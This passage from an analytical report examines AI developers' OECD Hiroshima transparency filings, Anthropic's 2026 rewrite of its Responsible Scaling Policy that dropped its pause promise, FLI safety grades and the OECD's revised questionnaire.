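Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They reviewed the 24 filings submitted by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed some people who had designed or used the form. The survey is the weakest part of their evidence, because they recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and about half knew of the form but not its details. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the study's ten authors had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it came out. Bogen and colleagues say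 donations did not influence their findings, which are not especially favorable to large companies.

They found that the filings ranged from 9 to 60 pages and that a third used links extensively. Most answers, even the relatively detailed ones, "remained high-level and difficult to verify". Companies seldom separated what they were already doing from what they planned to do. They described their red-teaming but rarely gave results such as error rates. The numbers in the five filings compared above fit this pattern, since they mostly measure effort. For example, OpenAI reported that its outside testers for GPT-4o spoke 45 languages between them, but not how often they got the model to misbehave.

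Bogen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the form, whose questions often fail to draw out details, but companies also chose how to answer. Some developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products, wrote long filings about governance that were vague about how their policies work in practice. Others gave "uniform, concise responses that pointed to external links". The researchers do not name the companies in either group, but the second description fits Anthropic's filing closely and fits the other four much less well. They call it a paradox that companies under intense public scrutiny, with the resources to answer in full, may provide less detail than others.

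A public ranking might change that, but the companies that file do not want one. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 organisations to file, most of them Japanese and four American. In June 2025 they presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework: Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, a post on the OECD's website, several participants strongly objected. They feared that simple rankings would distort incentives, discourage companies from taking part and lead them to write their reports to score well. The OECD's summary adds that a ranking could penalise honesty, since a company that admits a weakness might score below one that conceals it.

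These objections are serious because a voluntary scheme has nothing to publish if companies stay away. They also come from the organisations that a ranking would embarrass, and Bogen and colleagues suggest that some companies may resist comparison because it would expose gaps in their practices. They add that if outsiders cannot tell a strong filing from a weak one, a company does little for its reputation by writing a strong one. In the OECD's register for 2025, the entries for Microsoft's 60-page filing and Anthropic's 10-page filing, which is mostly links, are identical except for the company's name.

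## The 2026 changes: a new safety policy, a revised page and a second OECD filing

Anthropic's commitments page and its 2025 filing both refer readers to the RSP for thresholds and safeguards. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0, a complete rewrite that dropped the company's general promise to pause if its safeguards fell short.

### What became of the promise to pause

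Under version 2.2, in force from May 2025, if a model reached a danger threshold before the required safeguards were ready, Anthropic would first try interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or moving the model's weights to an isolated network. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It also promised not to train equally capable models in the meantime. If a model in training turned out to be that capable, Anthropic would "pause training" until its security was good enough.

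Anthropic left this procedure out of version 3.0 and divided its safety measures into two lists. One contains the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on its own. Version 3.0 still has capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not cause a catastrophe.

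The difference between the lists is greatest for automated research. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to protect any model that could dramatically speed up AI progress with at least enough security to stop state-level attackers from stealing it. Roughly that level of security is now a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep logs of all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish the findings.

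In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines roughly as models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all the competitors with such models have contained their risks, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic promises no delay if a careless competitor is close behind, although it gives this situation as its reason for the rewrite and considers it likely enough to prepare for.

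Anthropic will replace the general promise with published Risk Reports that explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. It may argue that its models add little to the risk that other developers already create. If that argument is a major reason for a decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors.

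### Version 3.0 beside the Seoul promise

In Seoul, Anthropic promised to stop if it could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, with no exception for careless competitors. Version 3.0 lets Anthropic continue while acknowledging that its models pose "significant risks in absolute terms", as long as it explains itself. If Anthropic did so after failing to bring a risk below its own threshold, it would, on a plain reading, break the Seoul promise. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so the new version weakened the promise but did not in itself break it.

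Anthropic's thresholds still describe what a model can do, regardless of what other models can do. Each company sets its own thresholds, so Anthropic might have a defence if it defined an intolerable risk as one that its models add to the risk from other companies' models, but it has not done this.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, researchers at the policy institute GovAI, say they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They add that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, while a report that describes the risk as too high but still justifies deployment will not cause the same alarm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first".

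The old promise had an exception, however. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. According to Williams and Freund, the first RSP, in force at the time of the Seoul summit, limited this clause to an "extreme emergency". Anthropic broadened it in the second version, which took effect in October 2024, five months after the summit. For well over a year before the rewrite, the policy therefore allowed an exception that the Seoul commitments do not, even though Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 that the policy helped to satisfy them.

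Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, makes a similar point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views. He writes that Anthropic had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but concedes that readers could easily get the impression of a binding promise. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic failed to correct that impression. They also write that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were lax. To use that exception, it would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and lobby the American government for regulation. It now starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

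The Seoul commitments let signatories change their approach if they publish their reasons, and Anthropic published several. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and slower laboratory studies were out of date by the time they finished. Anthropic also cited an anti-regulatory political climate and the difficulty of meeting the highest standards alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

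These are serious reasons, and Williams and Freund largely accept them. They conclude that openly dropping a promise is better than keeping one the company would not honour. However, Anthropic's announcement did not use the word "pause", and neither the announcement nor the new policy mentioned Seoul. Anthropic met its duty to give reasons for its new approach, but it did not explain how that approach fits its promise to stop.

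The commitments page is even less informative. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic writes only that it "updated the RSP to reflect our current understanding of AI". It still promises additional safeguards for models that reach certain thresholds. The page had never mentioned the promise to halt, so a reader who relies on it would not know that Anthropic had given up that promise.

Anthropic has since softened the new wording. In April, it said that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In version 3.4, effective from 8 July, it adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" even outside the situations in the appendix. This may be sincere, but Anthropic could do what it says here and still decide not to pause.

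### Other companies' promises to pause

Three of Anthropic's competitors drew the same criticism. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally". Some made their pledges depend on what competitors do.

Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. Most of the evidence was public, but five companies also answered a survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, the Seoul signatory also known as Zhipu. The institute averaged the experts' grades and kept the individual ones confidential. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for two areas. The information sharing area covers both Hiroshima reporting and the Seoul commitments.

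| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral AI | F | F | D- |

Anthropic's overall grade was the same as in the previous edition, which came out before the rewrite, and its grade for safety frameworks was still the highest of the nine. The experts evidently thought a weakened RSP was better than the alternatives. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risks and that several of the experts share its concerns, so the ranking of companies is probably more useful than the low grades.

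The institute treated the four cases differently. It tells Anthropic to reverse the change in RSP 3.0 and Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding" on pauses, but its main requests to OpenAI and Meta concern other weaknesses, such as the power of OpenAI's leaders to overrule their safety advisers. Google DeepMind had less to withdraw, because its earlier framework already had a condition about other developers.

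Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each would stop only if well-resourced competitors in several countries stopped at the same time, on terms everyone could verify.

### The commitments page in July 2026

The version of the page dated 23 July 2026 begins with the RSP, which Anthropic calls "our voluntary safety policy", and the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF). The FCF, published in December 2025, sets out how the company meets its legal duties under SB 53 (a Californian law on frontier AI) and other regulations.

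In version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and its references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund say it did so without explanation. The FCF covers all three, along with sabotage, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Anthropic labels the passage on the two policies as relevant to the Seoul commitments, but does not say which policy is the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

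The page also describes the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. They explain its decisions on whether to continue developing and deploying its models, which is the closest the page comes to the subject of stopping. Anthropic says the reports are "subject to review by independent external parties", but version 3.4 of the RSP requires outside review in only two cases: when a report both covers a model past the automated research threshold and has significant redactions, and when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review.

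The page still lists the three channels from August 2025 for employees with concerns: the anonymous channel, an emergency alert system and a general forum. It leaves out several protections in the RSP. Under the RSP, staff can choose who receives a report, and at least one recipient must be a board member if the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The page also does not mention the officer's role, although the role directly addresses paragraph VI of the Seoul text, on assigning responsibility.

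Two newer pledges appear among the labels. The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments ask companies to publish statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Anthropic cites its Economic Index for the first and its multilingual tests for the second. The Trusted Tech Alliance label appears under seven passages, on subjects such as security, privacy and corporate governance. Anthropic has also added an unlabelled promise to cover increases in consumers' electricity prices caused by its data centres.

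The Seoul label is on five passages, the same number as in the first archived version:

- the RSP and the FCF;
- risk identification;
- internal and external risk assessments;
- information sharing on risks;
- public reports on AI systems.

The Hiroshima code has 13. The passages on whistleblowing, cybersecurity and corporate governance all have the Hiroshima label and still lack the Seoul one.

### Version 2.0 of the OECD questionnaire

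The OECD launched a new version of its questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026. It said it wanted to extend the scheme beyond large model developers, particularly to smaller businesses. Organisations now begin by stating whether they develop models, develop applications or deploy them, and the OECD marks which questions are for each role. Most questions have boxes to tick, often followed by space for an explanation. This should make the form quicker to complete, although the first four sections alone contain more than 50 questions and follow-ups, compared with 39 in the whole of version 1.

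Question 1A of the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* is the most important addition for Seoul signatories. Companies must explain how they define thresholds at which severe risks would be "unreasonable" unless adequately mitigated, though a company without formal thresholds may describe its general policies instead. The question's wording closely follows paragraph II of the Seoul text, which the OECD cites in a footnote. Another question covers who decides whether to deploy a model and what safeguards must be in place first. Neither question covers whether the company would stop if it could not provide those safeguards.

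The boxes also make some omissions easier to see. Anthropic did not mention insider threats in 2025, but Version 2.0 has a compulsory question about them, with boxes for vetting staff, monitoring unauthorised access, training and escalation procedures. The ticks remain in the dated filing even if the company later rewrites its website.

But a tick shows little about the quality of a practice. A company that hired one outside tester for a week can tick "independent third-party red teaming" just as truthfully as one that hired a hundred for a year. The OECD gives companies space to name the metrics they use, but not to report their results. Companies can write more in the text boxes, but they can also paste in links, as Anthropic did in 2025.

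One of the copyright options has a different problem, which is that it isn't clear how it protects authors. Under safeguards for lawful data use, companies can tick a box saying their training is a "non-consumptive use" of the underlying data. This resembles an argument developers make for training on copyrighted works without permission. In 2025 Microsoft at least had to explain its legal position in its own words.

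### The 2026 filings and the Seoul signatories

Anthropic made its second filing with the OECD in 2026. The OECD published it on 2 October, along with 30 others, and lists it under the second quarter. The others include second filings from OpenAI and Microsoft and a first from Cohere, all listed under the third quarter. Another American entry for the second quarter is probably Google's.

That makes six of the 20 Seoul signatories that have ever filed:

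| Signatory | Filed in 2025 | Filed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 31 October | Not by 19 November |
| Anthropic | 15 April | Second quarter |
| Cohere | No | Third quarter |
| Google | 18 April | Second quarter (probably) |
| Microsoft | 15 April | Third quarter |
| OpenAI | 15 April | Third quarter |

Amazon's yearly filing is overdue, so the OECD could now remove the company from its public list. Amazon and Mistral AI were among the organisations that had pledged to use the new form, according to the OECD (2026). Mistral had not filed when the OECD published its latest entry on 19 November. Anthropic filed without being on the list of pledges.

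The other 13 signatories that have never filed are IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Magic, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. Some may be unable to file, because the OECD accepts filings only from organisations in eligible jurisdictions. The three Chinese companies and the two organisations from the United Arab Emirates are the most likely to be ineligible. A country need not belong to the G7 or the OECD, however, since the Indian company Infosys has filed. Eligibility does not explain why the other nine, including Mistral, have not filed, because they come from the United States, France and South Korea, and the OECD has published filings from all three countries.

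All six filers are among the 12 signatories whose safety frameworks METR had listed by December 2025. None of the other eight signatories has filed, so the questionnaire has only added a second account of companies that had already published a framework.
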